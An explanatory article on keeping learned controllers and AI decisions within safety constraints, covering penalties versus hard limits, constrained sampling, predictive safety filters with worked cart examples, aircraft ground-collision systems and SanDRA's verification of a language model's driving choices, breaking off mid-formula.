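# Trajectory optimisation and constraint-guided inference: keeping AI decisions within safety constraints

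## Constraints, penalties and the price of safety

Trajectory optimisation is the mathematics of choosing a whole sequence of states and actions at once, so that the sequence minimises a chosen quantity while obeying the laws of motion and a set of limits. Much of the early work, from the 1950s on, dealt with rocket launches and the climb of the first jets, and engineers now use it to plan the movements of robots, cars and spacecraft. Constraint-guided inference applies this idea to trained AI models. Inference means running a trained model to produce an output, and a constraint guides inference when the computation allows only permitted outputs. Both methods matter for AI safety because a model may do its task well overall even though nobody can guarantee that each output is acceptable.

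A neural network trained to deliver goods quickly by driving a cart around a warehouse might output a speed of 5 metres per second where the site limit is 3. The network is the task policy, the component that proposes actions to do the task. Its designers could retrain it with a reward for low speeds, which would make proposals above the limit rarer. Or they could put a small computation between the network and the motors that replaces the 5 with 3, the nearest speed within the limit.

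That swap is a projection, which replaces a proposal with the nearest point that meets the constraints. For a single number, projection replaces any value past the limit with the limit itself. For an action with several components, it requires a minimisation, a search for the permitted action closest to the proposal. The search is easy when the permitted set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted points stays inside the set, because there is then only one nearest point. Obstacles make the permitted set non-convex. If a pillar is straight ahead, swerving left and swerving right may be equally close to the proposed path, and averaging the two would cause a collision.

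### Planning a whole trajectory

A speed limit concerns one moment, but most harms take time to unfold, so the constraint has to cover a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions over time. Power and Berenson, in *Constrained Stein Variational Trajectory Optimization*, set out the general problem. Write τ for the trajectory, xₜ for the state at step t and uₜ for the action. Then:

- minimise the cost C(τ)
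- subject to xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁) at every step, g(τ) ≤ 0, h(τ) = 0, and upper and lower bounds on each state and action.

The function f models the world by giving the next state from the present state and action. In the paper's example, a robot sands a table. An equality h(τ) = 0 keeps the tool on the table's surface, and inequalities g(τ) ≤ 0 keep the force between a minimum and a maximum. The problem is feasible when at least one trajectory meets all the constraints. The laws of motion are also a constraint, because a robot cannot carry out a plan that breaks them, even if the plan scores well on the objective and looks safe.

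A plan computed once soon becomes outdated, because the floor is slippery or a person walks in. Model predictive control (MPC), which refineries and chemical plants have used since the 1980s, addresses this by planning over a finite horizon, executing only the first step, measuring the system's new state, and planning again. A cart that replans every tenth of a second with a horizon of twenty steps looks two seconds ahead. Repeated measurement corrects for a good deal of error in f, but the plan does not account for anything beyond those two seconds. It can respect every limit up to its last step and still leave the cart in a position where a crash is unavoidable.

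### Allowed now, safe later

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it is in the allowed set, the states that satisfy the constraint now. But no driver could prevent the crash, so the car is outside the safe set, the smaller set of states from which some course of action stays in the allowed set for ever.

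A car moving at speed v that can brake at a constant rate a is in the safe set if its distance to the wall is at least v²/2a. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, a fair figure for a dry road, a car at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres to stop. At two feet from the wall, the highest safe speed is about 7 miles per hour.

Applying the rule "never enter a forbidden state" step by step is not enough to ensure safety. According to *Safe Value Functions* (2021), the rule may eventually become impossible to obey, because some states have not yet failed but can no longer avoid failure. The largest safe set is called the viability kernel, and under the definition used in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), every state outside it leads to a violation in finite time. The mistake that makes a violation unavoidable therefore happens before the violation itself, sometimes long before.

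Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which acting before a safety constraint was reached saved a pilot's life. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The constraint only forbids touching the ground, but the system had to act while a pull-up could still work.

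Staying inside the safe set reduces performance, since the car must slow down while it is still breaking no rule. The set is also hard to compute. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that tabulating it requires a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At a hundred grid points per variable, two variables need ten thousand points and six need a trillion. A common way to avoid this in MPC is to require every plan to end in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still. Safety filters, which check a task policy's proposed action and change it when it would lead to a violation, can do the same.

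### Why a penalty is not a limit

So far every constraint has been a hard constraint, which every output must meet even if task performance suffers. The usual alternative in machine learning is a soft constraint, which adds a penalty for violations to the objective, so the optimiser can accept a violation if it improves the rest of the objective enough. The cart example shows the difference.

Let the task cost of a speed u be (u − 5)², the squared difference from the network's proposed speed of 5. Under the hard limit u ≤ 3, the best choice is u = 3, at cost 4. If we replace the limit with a quadratic penalty of weight 9 on the excess, the optimiser minimises (u − 5)² + 9(u − 3)² for speeds above 3. Setting the derivative to zero gives 20u = 64, so u = 3.2 and the cart still exceeds the limit. At this speed the task cost is 3.24 and the penalty is 0.36, for a total of 3.6, which is less than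 the cost of 4 at u = 3.

A heavier weight shrinks the violation but never removes it. For weight w the answer is 3 + 2/(1 + w), which is above 3 for every finite w. This happens because a quadratic penalty is almost flat where it starts. At weight 9, going over by 0.01 adds 0.0009 in penalty and lowers the task cost by about 0.04, and at any finite weight, exceeding the limit by a small enough amount reduces the total. A penalty proportional to the excess has no flat part, so it behaves differently.

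| Penalty weight | Speed chosen, quadratic penalty | Speed chosen, linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 99 | 3.02 | 3.0 |

A linear penalty with a weight of 4 or more gives exactly the constrained answer. This threshold is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the minimum objective value rises as the limit tightens. With a limit of c, the minimum is (5 − c)², which at c = 3 rises by 4 per unit of tightening. That rate is accurate only for small changes. Tightening the limit to 2.9 raises the minimum from 4 to 4.41, close to the predicted 4.4, but tightening it to 2 raises the minimum to 9, an increase of 5 instead of 4. The multiplier is the price of safety in this narrow sense, and a linear penalty works when its weight is at least as large.

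The multiplier changes with the network's proposal. If the network next proposes 8 metres per second, the multiplier rises to 10, and the linear penalty of weight 4 that worked before gives a speed of 6, twice the limit. The hard constraint gives 3 in both cases. A fixed penalty fails worst when the task policy's proposal is furthest beyond the limit, which is presumably when the limit matters most.

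For some problems, no penalty weight works. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, gives the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to a ceiling on sin x. With a ceiling of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. The common practice is to minimise a weighted sum, cos x + c·sin x. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, double the ceiling. For any c above 1, it jumps to 0, where sin x is well below the ceiling but cos x is 1, its highest value. The curve of the weighted sum bulges upwards, so its lowest points are always at the ends of the range and never at π/6. A large enough penalty on only the amount by which sin x exceeds the ceiling would give π/6, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of that kind from their criticism.

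They object that a penalty weight sets how much of one objective to trade for another, when the designer wanted to reach a specific level. A search over penalty weights took seven full training runs to produce a network with at least half of its parameters at zero. They favour methods that treat the multiplier as another unknown, raising it while the constraint is violated and lowering it when there is slack. One run of such a method can be enough. Their point about accountability also seems right. A stated limit is either met or not, whereas lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but can pass for ordinary tuning.

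[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "They also make a point about accountability: a stated limit is either met or not, whereas lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement and passes for ordinary tuning."]

Ramirez and colleagues discuss training and concede that a constraint that holds on the training data may not hold on new data. This is a good part of the reason to enforce limits at inference.

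Soft constraints are still useful when a hard-constrained problem has no feasible solution. For example, a gust of wind can push a drone past its boundary, and the solver may then return nothing just when a solution is most needed. Schoellig and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to relax g ≤ 0 to g ≤ ε and penalise the slack ε heavily. If the problem is convex and the linear part of the penalty is large enough, violations occur only when the hard problem has no solution. The constrained Markov decision process is a looser formulation that limits only the expected total safety cost, so single runs may exceed the limit.

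### Restricting a distribution

A language model or an image generator assigns a probability p(x) to every possible output x, and running it draws one output at random from this distribution. If S is the set of permitted outputs and p(S) is their total probability, constraint-guided inference means drawing from p(x | x in S), which is p(x)/p(S) for permitted outputs and zero for all others.

Many other distributions also avoid forbidden outputs, including one that repeats a single harmless sentence for ever. The conditioned distribution is special because it changes the model least. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), the average under q of ln(q(x)/p(x)), in units called nats. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, give a short proof. For any q that puts all its probability on S,

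KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p(· | S)) − ln p(S).

The last term is the same for every such q. The first is never negative and is zero only when q is the conditioned distribution. The conditioned distribution is therefore the closest such q to the model, at a distance of −ln p(S).

Suppose a model gives probability 0.90 to a forbidden reply and 0.08 and 0.02 to two permitted ones. Conditioning on the constraint raises the permitted replies to 0.8 and 0.2, which keeps their four-to-one ratio and moves the distribution −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats, from the original. Always giving the likelier permitted reply would move it 2.5 nats. If the model already gave 99% of its probability to permitted replies, conditioning would move it only 0.01 nats, so the size of the change depends on how much probability the model originally gave to forbidden replies.

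The simplest way to sample from the conditioned distribution is to draw outputs until one passes the check. This takes 1/p(S) draws on average, or ten in the example. Kim and colleagues sampled 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small language model, and accepted only those containing the string "amazing". About one draw in 435 passed, a distance of about 6.1 nats. Their method, GUARD, first trains a second model to imitate the conditioned distribution and then filters its outputs. This raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416 but slightly distorted the distribution.

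The filter is still useful after such training because standard fine-tuning never brings a token's probability to exactly zero, as Kim and colleagues point out, so a forbidden text remains possible. *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (2026) attributes the same weakness in other generative models to finite capacity and limited samples. But according to *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (2026), filtering finished outputs wastes nearly every draw when permitted outputs are rare, so enforcement then typically has to alter the whole generation process.

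*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on interpreting vision models, shows that a soft constraint, which sets a required average for a score s, leads to a distribution proportional to p(x)·exp(βs(x)). This changes the probabilities of outcomes without excluding any. In the three-reply example, requiring a permitted reply 95% of the time gives a KL divergence from the original distribution of 2.0 nats instead of 2.3, and one reply in twenty is still the forbidden one.

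Trajectory optimisation can be described in the same way. Power and Berenson weight each trajectory by exp(−γC(τ)), where γ sets how strongly low cost is favoured, and require the constraints to hold with probability 1. For the cart, this weighting turns (u − 5)² into a bell curve centred on 5. If the curve is cut off at 3, the most probable remaining speed is 3, the same result as projection.

Under both views, answers tend to fall near the edge of what the constraint permits. The projected speed is exactly at the limit, and a standard bell curve restricted to values above 3 averages only about 3.28. An answer on the edge leaves no margin for error in the set-up.

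### What a guarantee assumes

Any guarantee of this kind depends on three assumptions that need checking: the written constraint covers the harm it is meant to prevent, the model of the world is accurate, and the solver finds a feasible answer in time.

A constraint is a mathematical stand-in for something people care about. The cart can stay within its speed limit and still run into someone at 2 metres per second. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for text. If the filter misjudges whether outputs meet the real requirement, GUARD can satisfy the filter perfectly and still produce undesirable text. More computation does not fix this, because the solver works only with the constraint as written.

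If the model of the world is wrong, the safe set computed from it can include unsafe states. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the car at 100 miles per hour needs 250 metres to stop instead of 125, so a safe set computed for a dry road wrongly includes every distance between the two. Hobbs and colleagues state that a significant deviation between the real system and its model invalidates the guarantee. Designers can allow for a range of disturbances and plan for the worst of them, but this reduces performance, and someone still has to show that real disturbances stay within that range.

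Power and Berenson state that no practical algorithm for their problem can guarantee exact constraint satisfaction, because the constraints may be non-convex and computing time is limited. In their simulated wrench-turning task, their own method succeeded in 20 of 20 trials, a penalty-based method in 19, and IPOPT, a widely used general solver, in 12. Sampling can also run out of time. At the acceptance rate of 0.0023 that Kim and colleagues measured, a system limited to 1,000 draws would find no acceptable sample about one time in ten. It then needs a fallback, such as braking or declining to answer, and the guarantee depends on how safe that fallback is.

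## A predictive safety filter around a learned controller

A cart can leave its safe set even when its speed is capped. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed a predictive safety filter for this problem. The filter replaces the task policy's proposed input with the nearest input for which it can predict a trajectory that meets every limit and ends in a state engineers already know to be safe.

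Wabersich and Zeilinger built the filter for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error and so will try some bad actions. The filter needs only the controller's latest proposed action, so it can work with a neural network, a hand-written controller or a human driver. The filter does not have to do the task well. Wabersich and Zeilinger argue that keeping a system within limits is generally simpler than finding the best way to control it, which is a good reason to separate the two jobs.

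Older filters computed a whole safe set in advance. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) write in *Predictive control barrier functions* that this usually means either accepting a crude, over-cautious approximation or limiting the filter to systems with three or four state variables. The predictive filter computes one safe plan from the current state at every time step, which moves most of the computation from design to operation.

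### The optimisation problem

At time k the filter measures the state x(k), receives the proposal u_L, and looks for a sequence of N inputs u₀, …, u_N₋₁ that solves this problem:

- minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖
- subject to x₀ = x(k)
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), with xᵢ in X and uᵢ in U, for i = 0, …, N − 1
- x_N in S.

Here f is the model of the system, X is the allowed set, and U contains the inputs that the motors and brakes can deliver. S is the terminal safe set, a set of states from which a known controller keeps the system safe indefinitely.

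The objective depends only on the first input, u₀. The rest of the plan shows that a safe continuation exists. If the proposed input has a safe continuation, the minimum distance is zero and the filter passes the proposal unchanged. Otherwise the system executes the nearest u₀ that has one. As in other forms of MPC, the filter then plans again at the next step.

S can be quite small. The filter can protect every state from which the system can reach S within N steps without breaking a limit, and this region grows with a longer horizon or a larger S. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) used a miniature race car. Memory and processing time limited the horizon, so they focused on enlarging S. A car that faces forwards near the centre line at a steady speed is safe if some controller can hold it there, and they computed a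 set of such states that stays valid over a range of road curvatures. Their model had six state variables and included loss of tyre grip.

### The cart and the wall

Suppose a cart is 10 m from a wall and moving towards it at 5 m/s, with brakes that can decelerate it at 2 m/s². It needs 5²/(2 × 2) = 6.25 m to stop, so it is in the safe set. The task policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second. After that second, the cart would have covered 6 m and reached 7 m/s, so it would need 12.25 m to stop and have only 4 m left.

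Let the terminal safe set be standing still short of the wall, with full braking as the way to get there. If the cart accelerates at a for one second, it covers 5 + a/2 metres and reaches a speed of 5 + a. Stopping then takes another (5 + a)²/4 metres. The plan is feasible if

5 + a/2 + (5 + a)²/4 ≤ 10,

which simplifies to a² + 12a + 5 ≤ 0. The largest a that satisfies this is √31 − 6, or about −0.43. The filter therefore turns a proposal to speed up into gentle braking.

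One second later the cart is moving at 4.57 m/s and is 5.22 m from the wall, exactly the distance it needs to stop under full braking. If the policy proposes +2 again, the filter can allow only −2. The objective counted only the correction at the current step, so the small first correction led to the largest possible second one. On real machines this causes jerky motion.

### Why yesterday's plan still works

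Recursive feasibility means that if the filter's planning problem has a solution once, it has one at every later step. Without this property, the filter could approve an input now and find no safe plan at the next step, which would make it of little use. The proof constructs the next plan from the last one. For now, the proof assumes that the model is exact and that the safe controller for S keeps the system inside S.

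1. At time k the solver finds inputs u₀, …, u_N₋₁ that lead through the states x₁, …, x_N, with x_N in S. The system executes u₀. Because the model is exact, the system is now in state x₁.
2. The remaining inputs u₁, …, u_N₋₁ lead from x₁ through x₂ and onwards to x_N. These states and inputs met the limits in the old plan, and the limits have not changed.
3. This leftover plan has only N − 1 inputs. Since x_N is in S, the safe controller can supply one more input that keeps the system in S.
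4. The extended plan has N inputs, meets every limit and ends in S, so the problem at time k + 1 is feasible. The same argument then applies at k + 2, and so on without end.

For the cart, the plan after the first second is to keep braking at 2 m/s² and then remain at rest.

The policy's proposal appears only in the objective, so it affects which feasible plan the solver picks but not whether one exists. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the proposal, and the guarantee holds for an untrained network as well as for a well-trained one.

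The 2018 version of the filter assumes a little less about S. The safe controller must keep the system within its limits but may let it drift out of S, so step 3 can fail. When the full-length problem is infeasible, the algorithm solves it again with a horizon one step shorter. The leftover plan always solves this shorter problem. If this keeps happening, the horizon shrinks until the system reaches S, and the safe controller takes over.

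### What tightening does for model error

Now suppose the brakes deliver only 1.6 m/s². The cart slows gently for the first second as planned and then brakes as hard as it can. It needs 6.52 m to stop from 4.57 m/s but has only 5.22 m, so it hits the wall at about 2 m/s. The proof fails at step 1, which requires the real state to match the predicted one.

A filter designed for braking of 1.6 m/s² would have allowed an acceleration of at most −0.84 m/s² in the first second. If the brakes then worked at full strength, the backup stop would end about 1.1 m short of the wall because of this extra caution.

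Most model errors are less simple than a weak brake. Wabersich and Zeilinger handle them with constraint tightening, which requires the plan to stay further inside the limits the further ahead it looks. If we scale each limit so that it reads "at most 1", the i-th planned state must stay below 1 − εᵢ, where

εᵢ = ε(1 + √ρ + … + (√ρ)ⁱ⁻¹) = ε(1 − (√ρ)ⁱ)/(1 − √ρ).

The number ε sets the size of the margin. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback could return the system to a planned path after a disturbance.

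The formula makes it possible to repair the old plan. After one step the real state differs slightly from the prediction, so the old plan starts from the wrong place. With feedback, the gap between the old path and the repaired one is multiplied by at most √ρ at each step. The state that was i + 1 steps ahead is now i steps ahead, so the limit on it has loosened by εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ = ε(√ρ)ⁱ. This extra room shrinks at the same rate as the bound on the gap, so if the initial error is small enough compared with ε, the repaired plan stays within the limits at every step. The proof only requires that the feedback controller exists, and the filter never runs it.

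The resulting theorem assumes that the first problem is feasible and that, with probability at least p, the model's error stays below a sufficiently small bound throughout the run. The system then meets all its limits throughout the run with probability at least p. The theorem shows that such a bound exists for every ε, but finding it is difficult. Wabersich and Zeilinger's simple design procedure is to run many simulations and reduce the tolerated error until none of them breaks a tightened limit. Because this tests only a sample of possible runs, the guarantee in practice is weaker than the theorem's.

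A learned model is also more accurate in some regions than in others. The filter therefore has one more constraint, which keeps each plan in regions where the model's error estimate is small. These regions grow as the system collects data, so the policy can explore more.

### The pendulum experiment

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees). The motor's maximum torque of 0.6 newton-metres was less than the 0.74 needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so the pendulum had to build momentum. The safety limits were −60 and 185 degrees, which left only 5 degrees for overshooting the top. At the start, the model had only a little data from around the hanging position.

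The learner chose only one number, the time at which the motor switches from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other. Each attempt lasted 70 steps of 0.05 seconds. The terminal safe set contained the states in which the pendulum was within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and moving slowly, and the safe controller for that set switched the motor off. Every plan therefore had to bring the pendulum back to this set within its horizon of 20 steps, or one second.

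After eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, the pendulum reached the top without ever breaking a limit. The same learning policy broke limits when it ran without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

The experiment used ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99. With these values, the tightening formula withholds 2% of each limit one step ahead, about 20% at ten steps and 38% at twenty. At 58 steps the margin would exceed the limit, so no plan could be feasible. A longer horizon normally makes a filter more permissive, but with a fixed margin of this kind, extending the horizon beyond some point makes the filter more restrictive.

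The demonstration used one simulated system with two state variables. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose ε and ρ by sampling simulations, so the result shows that the method can work, but not how tight the theorem's error bound is.

### What the filter costs on real machines

Tearle and colleagues tested their filter on the physical race car with human drivers and with a neural network that imitated a driver. They report that the filter kept the car on the track during aggressive driving. They added a small penalty on rapid changes of input to prevent the controls from switching rapidly between the driver's command and the filter's at the edge of the track.

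The drone experiment in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) focuses on this kind of flickering, also called chattering. Chattering occurs when the controller steers towards a limit, the filter pushes the system back, and the controller steers towards the limit again. To reduce it, the multi-step filter simulates what the controller would propose over the next M steps and minimises the weighted sum of all M corrections. With M = 1, this is the original filter. Recursive feasibility still holds because only the objective has changed.

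They flew a Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor, along a path that swung 1.5 m to either side, while the limits allowed 0.75 m and a speed of 0.5 m/s. The controller was conventional and ignored the limits. They tested each filter on five flights of 497 time steps, and the table gives the averages.

| Filter | Steps changed | Share of steps | Overall size of corrections (m) | Largest correction (m) | Variation in commands (m/s) |
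|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 2.59 |
| One-step | 76 | 15% | 2.96 | 0.46 | 30.26 |
| One-step with smoothing penalty | 299.4 | 60% | 2.67 | 0.44 | 15.86 |
| Two-step | 81 | 16% | 2.89 | 0.45 | 23.21 |
| Five-step | 175.4 | 35% | 2.51 | 0.42 | 13.69 |
| Ten-step | 194.2 | 39% | 2.03 | 0.30 | 6.18 |

The ten-step filter intervened two and a half times as often as the one-step filter but disturbed the flight less. It acted earlier and more gently, and it cut the drone's oscillation near the limit from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The share of steps a filter changes is therefore a poor measure of how much it disturbs the flight. The smoothing penalty did worse than the ten-step filter in every column, but in this test it had the same weight as closeness to the proposal. Tearle and colleagues used a much smaller weight, so the comparison probably understates how well the penalty can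 work.

Looking further ahead takes more computing time. In simulation, the ten-step problem took about 60% longer to solve than the one-step problem. The filter must also query the controller about states that have not occurred yet, which is possible with a neural network but not with a human operator.

Allowing for model error also made the filter conservative. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set their error bound to the largest mismatch they had seen in flights made to fit the model, which was large enough that the filtered drone never came close to the position limits. The error could still exceed this bound in other flights. The researchers point out that chattering produces rapid commands that the fitting flights may not have covered, so a filter that chatters can undermine the error bound its guarantee depends on.

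A system can also stay within its limits without ever settling. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, note that a car could weave within its lane for ever without breaking a constraint. They limit the plan's total deviation from a reference path and lower that limit at every step, so the car has to converge on the path. The added constraint leaves the driver or policy less freedom. They suggest using it for tasks such as lane keeping and omitting it when engineers are only collecting data.

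Later tests have used larger or more complicated machines. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a predictive filter on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, that moves planned footholds away from objects on the floor. The filter intervened less aggressively with a horizon of eight steps than with a shorter one. The optimiser ran on an external computer and was sometimes slow, but the robot stayed stable because a separate policy kept tracking the most recent footholds 50 times a second. All hardware runs succeeded.

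Designers can also replace the optimiser with a short list of candidate actions. The racing filter in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) tries 57 candidates around the proposed action. For each one, it predicts 15 steps in which the car takes the action, then brakes while steering towards the centre line. It picks the candidate closest to the proposed action that keeps the car on a track narrowed by 2 cm. This may miss a closer permitted action, but the amount of computation is known in advance.

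*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) tested a different kind of safety filter, based on reachable sets, on a full-size electric car while a professional driver tried to steer out of a corridor. The filter kept the car inside, even with wrong values for the road's grip. Near the boundary, it often reversed the driver's steering instead of reducing it. The hardware runs covered only grip errors that had caused no violations in simulation, so they do not show where the filter would fail on a real road.

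*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a remotely operated humanoid whose safety filter had to let it reach one switch and keep it away from another. In each of 12 attempts, the operator used the correct switch and then deliberately moved towards the wrong one. The robot never touched or operated the wrong switch. The filter changed the operator's command in 8.45% of eligible control cycles in one configuration and 26.78% in another, but the robot spent different amounts of time near the boundary in each, so these figures do not show which configuration was harder. Filtering and sending a command took 5.5 to 5.7 milliseconds on average and 22.2 milliseconds at worst.

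The filter's worst-case delay matters more than its average delay, because a correct answer that arrives late is based on an old state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, lists what a filter needs besides correct optimisation: recent state estimates with justified error bounds, available corrective actions, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

### When no safe plan exists

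Recursive feasibility depends on a feasible start and on errors that stay within the assumed bound. If either condition fails, the problem can become infeasible, as it did for the drone in the gust of wind.

With the weak brakes, this happens before the cart reaches the wall. After one second of full braking, the cart is 1.45 m from the wall and moving at 2.97 m/s. The filter's model still assumes braking of 2 m/s², but even at that rate the cart would need 2.20 m to stop.

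A simple fix is to split the problem into two optimisations. The first finds the smallest possible violations of the limits, and the second finds the input closest to the proposal among plans that violate the limits by no more than that. For the cart, the smallest possible overrun according to the model is about 0.75 m. Only full braking achieves it, so the cart brakes fully. When the original problem is feasible, the smallest violation is zero, so the solution is unchanged.

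This always produces an input, but Wabersich and Zeilinger showed in 2021 that it may not bring the system back within its limits. Shifting the old plan forward by one step, as in the proof of recursive feasibility, can leave the total violation unchanged. They solve this with another form of tightening, which makes the limit on the state i steps ahead stricter by an amount Δᵢ that grows with i. One time step later, the state planned for step i + 1 is at step i, where the limit is slightly looser, so any violation is smaller.

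The plan may also end outside the terminal safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger handle this case with a control barrier function, which here measures how far a state is from that set. Some available input can always reduce this measure. The filter adds it, with a large weight, to the violations along the plan. They prove that the minimum of this sum decreases at each step until it reaches or approaches zero, provided that the system starts within a certain region around the safe set and there are no further disturbances. The filter never relaxes the limits on inputs, because these are physical limits, such as a car's maximum braking force.

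They tested the mechanism in simulation on a small linear system and on a car that had to stay within 2 m of a centre line. They started the car at the extreme points of the region covered by the proof, and it returned to the safe set every time. They also suggest training a neural network to approximate the measure, which would save computing time but make the guarantee depend on the quality of the approximation.

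This kind of recovery is useful for limits a system can cross and come back from, such as a lane marking or a temperature ceiling. It would not help the cart, which is already braking as hard as it can and would still hit the wall at about 2 m/s. For a limit like the wall, the safety margin has to be in place beforehand.

### The F-16 and the X-62A

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force has used since 2014, is a simpler filter. It saved the unconscious student pilot over Arizona in 2016. Its fallback is always the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at about five times the force of gravity, so it does not search for a plan.

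The system repeatedly predicts the path this manoeuvre would follow from the aircraft's current state and compares it with a stored terrain map. As long as the predicted path clears the ground by more than a set margin, the pilot's commands go through unchanged. When the predicted clearance falls to that margin, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The manoeuvre is a single backup plan, and the system checks whether it is still feasible and carries it out at the last moment when it is.

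Its designers ranked three requirements, from highest to lowest priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Collision avoidance is the system's purpose, but it ranks last because fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive steeply, and they would not trust a system that kept pulling them out of these manoeuvres. A larger margin would prevent some additional crashes but cause more unwanted interventions. The predictive filter has the opposite ranking, since it treats the limits as hard and minimises interference only among the inputs that meet them.

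The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, which is not hard when a pilot is unconscious in a dive. The number of saves alone does not give a failure rate, which also depends on how many crashes the system should have prevented but did not.

The F-16's filter corrects a human pilot, whereas the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School, lets AI agents fly with humans as the backup. It was originally an in-flight simulator, which can imitate how other aircraft handle, and its monitoring system returns control to a safety pilot when the aircraft exceeds set limits. In 2023 AI agents flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in 2024 that safety pilots on board had a switch to disengage the AI but did not need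 to use it during the dogfights.

This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about the agents themselves. A pilot has no reason to use the switch if an automatic limit has already dealt with a bad command, so judging the agents would also require knowing how often the automatic limits activated.

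## Checking a language model's driving decisions with reachable sets: SanDRA

Predictive safety filters correct numerical commands, such as an acceleration or a steering angle. A language model that drives a car proposes less precise actions, such as speeding up and moving to the right-hand lane, and whether these are safe depends on what other drivers do next. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) presents a system, SanDRA, that checks such proposals. The language model is the task policy and ranks a few driving actions from best to worst. A separate program goes down the list until it finds one that it can verify as safe. If none passes, the car follows a fail-safe plan that the program has already computed.

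Language models contain a good deal of knowledge about traffic and can follow requests such as "drive faster", but they also hallucinate and model vehicle motion poorly. Earlier systems checked safety with hand-written rules, another language model or measures such as time to collision, and Lin and colleagues found no formal guarantee in any of them.

SanDRA checks each decision while the car is driving, a method called online verification. Althoff and Dolan (2014) tried online verification on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*. The alternative is to test the car thoroughly beforehand. Koschi (2021) reports in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* that demonstrating with 95% confidence that a system's fatality rate is 20% better than that of human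 drivers requires 7.99 billion kilometres of driving, or about 12 years of non-stop driving by 1,000 cars.

### From a traffic scene to a formula

SanDRA first uses templates to turn scene data into text. The text gives the type of road, the weather, the neighbouring lanes, and the car's speed, steering angle and acceleration. It also lists the relevant road users nearby, with their lane, distance and speed. The prompt offers only actions that the road allows, so it leaves out lane changes when there is no lane beside the car. The language model reasons step by step and returns a ranked list, usually of three pairs, each combining a speed action with a lane action.

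The program translates each action into temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. G means "at every step up to the horizon" and F means "at some step". FG means that a condition becomes true at some step and stays true until the horizon.

| Action | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | G(−0.2 ≤ a ≤ 0.2) | Acceleration a stays within 0.2 m/s² of zero |
| Accelerate | G(a > 0.2) | The car speeds up throughout |
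| Decelerate | G(a < −0.2) | The car slows down throughout |
| Stop | FG(standstill) | The car comes to rest and stays there |
| Follow lane | G(in current lane) | The car never leaves its lane |
| Move left or right | FG(in that lane) | The car reaches the lane and stays in it |

Speeding up in the current lane becomes G(a > 0.2) ∧ G(in current lane), where ∧ means "and". The program then adds the traffic rules in the same notation, so that a single specification covers both the proposed action and the law. The experiments used three German rules: keep a safe distance, do not brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limit. The first becomes G(car ahead → safe distance), which means that the gap must be large enough whenever there is a car ahead.

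Lin and colleagues also tried writing the rules into the prompt. This made the first proposal pass the safety check slightly more often, but the effect was so small that they left the rules out of the standard prompt and relied on the formula.

### The price of a worst case

The German rule on safe distance requires a driver to be able to stop safely even if the car ahead brakes suddenly. The formal version takes the follower's stopping distance and subtracts the leader's:

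d = v·t + v²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L)

Here v is the follower's speed, t its reaction time and b its maximum deceleration. The leader's speed and maximum deceleration are v_L and b_L.

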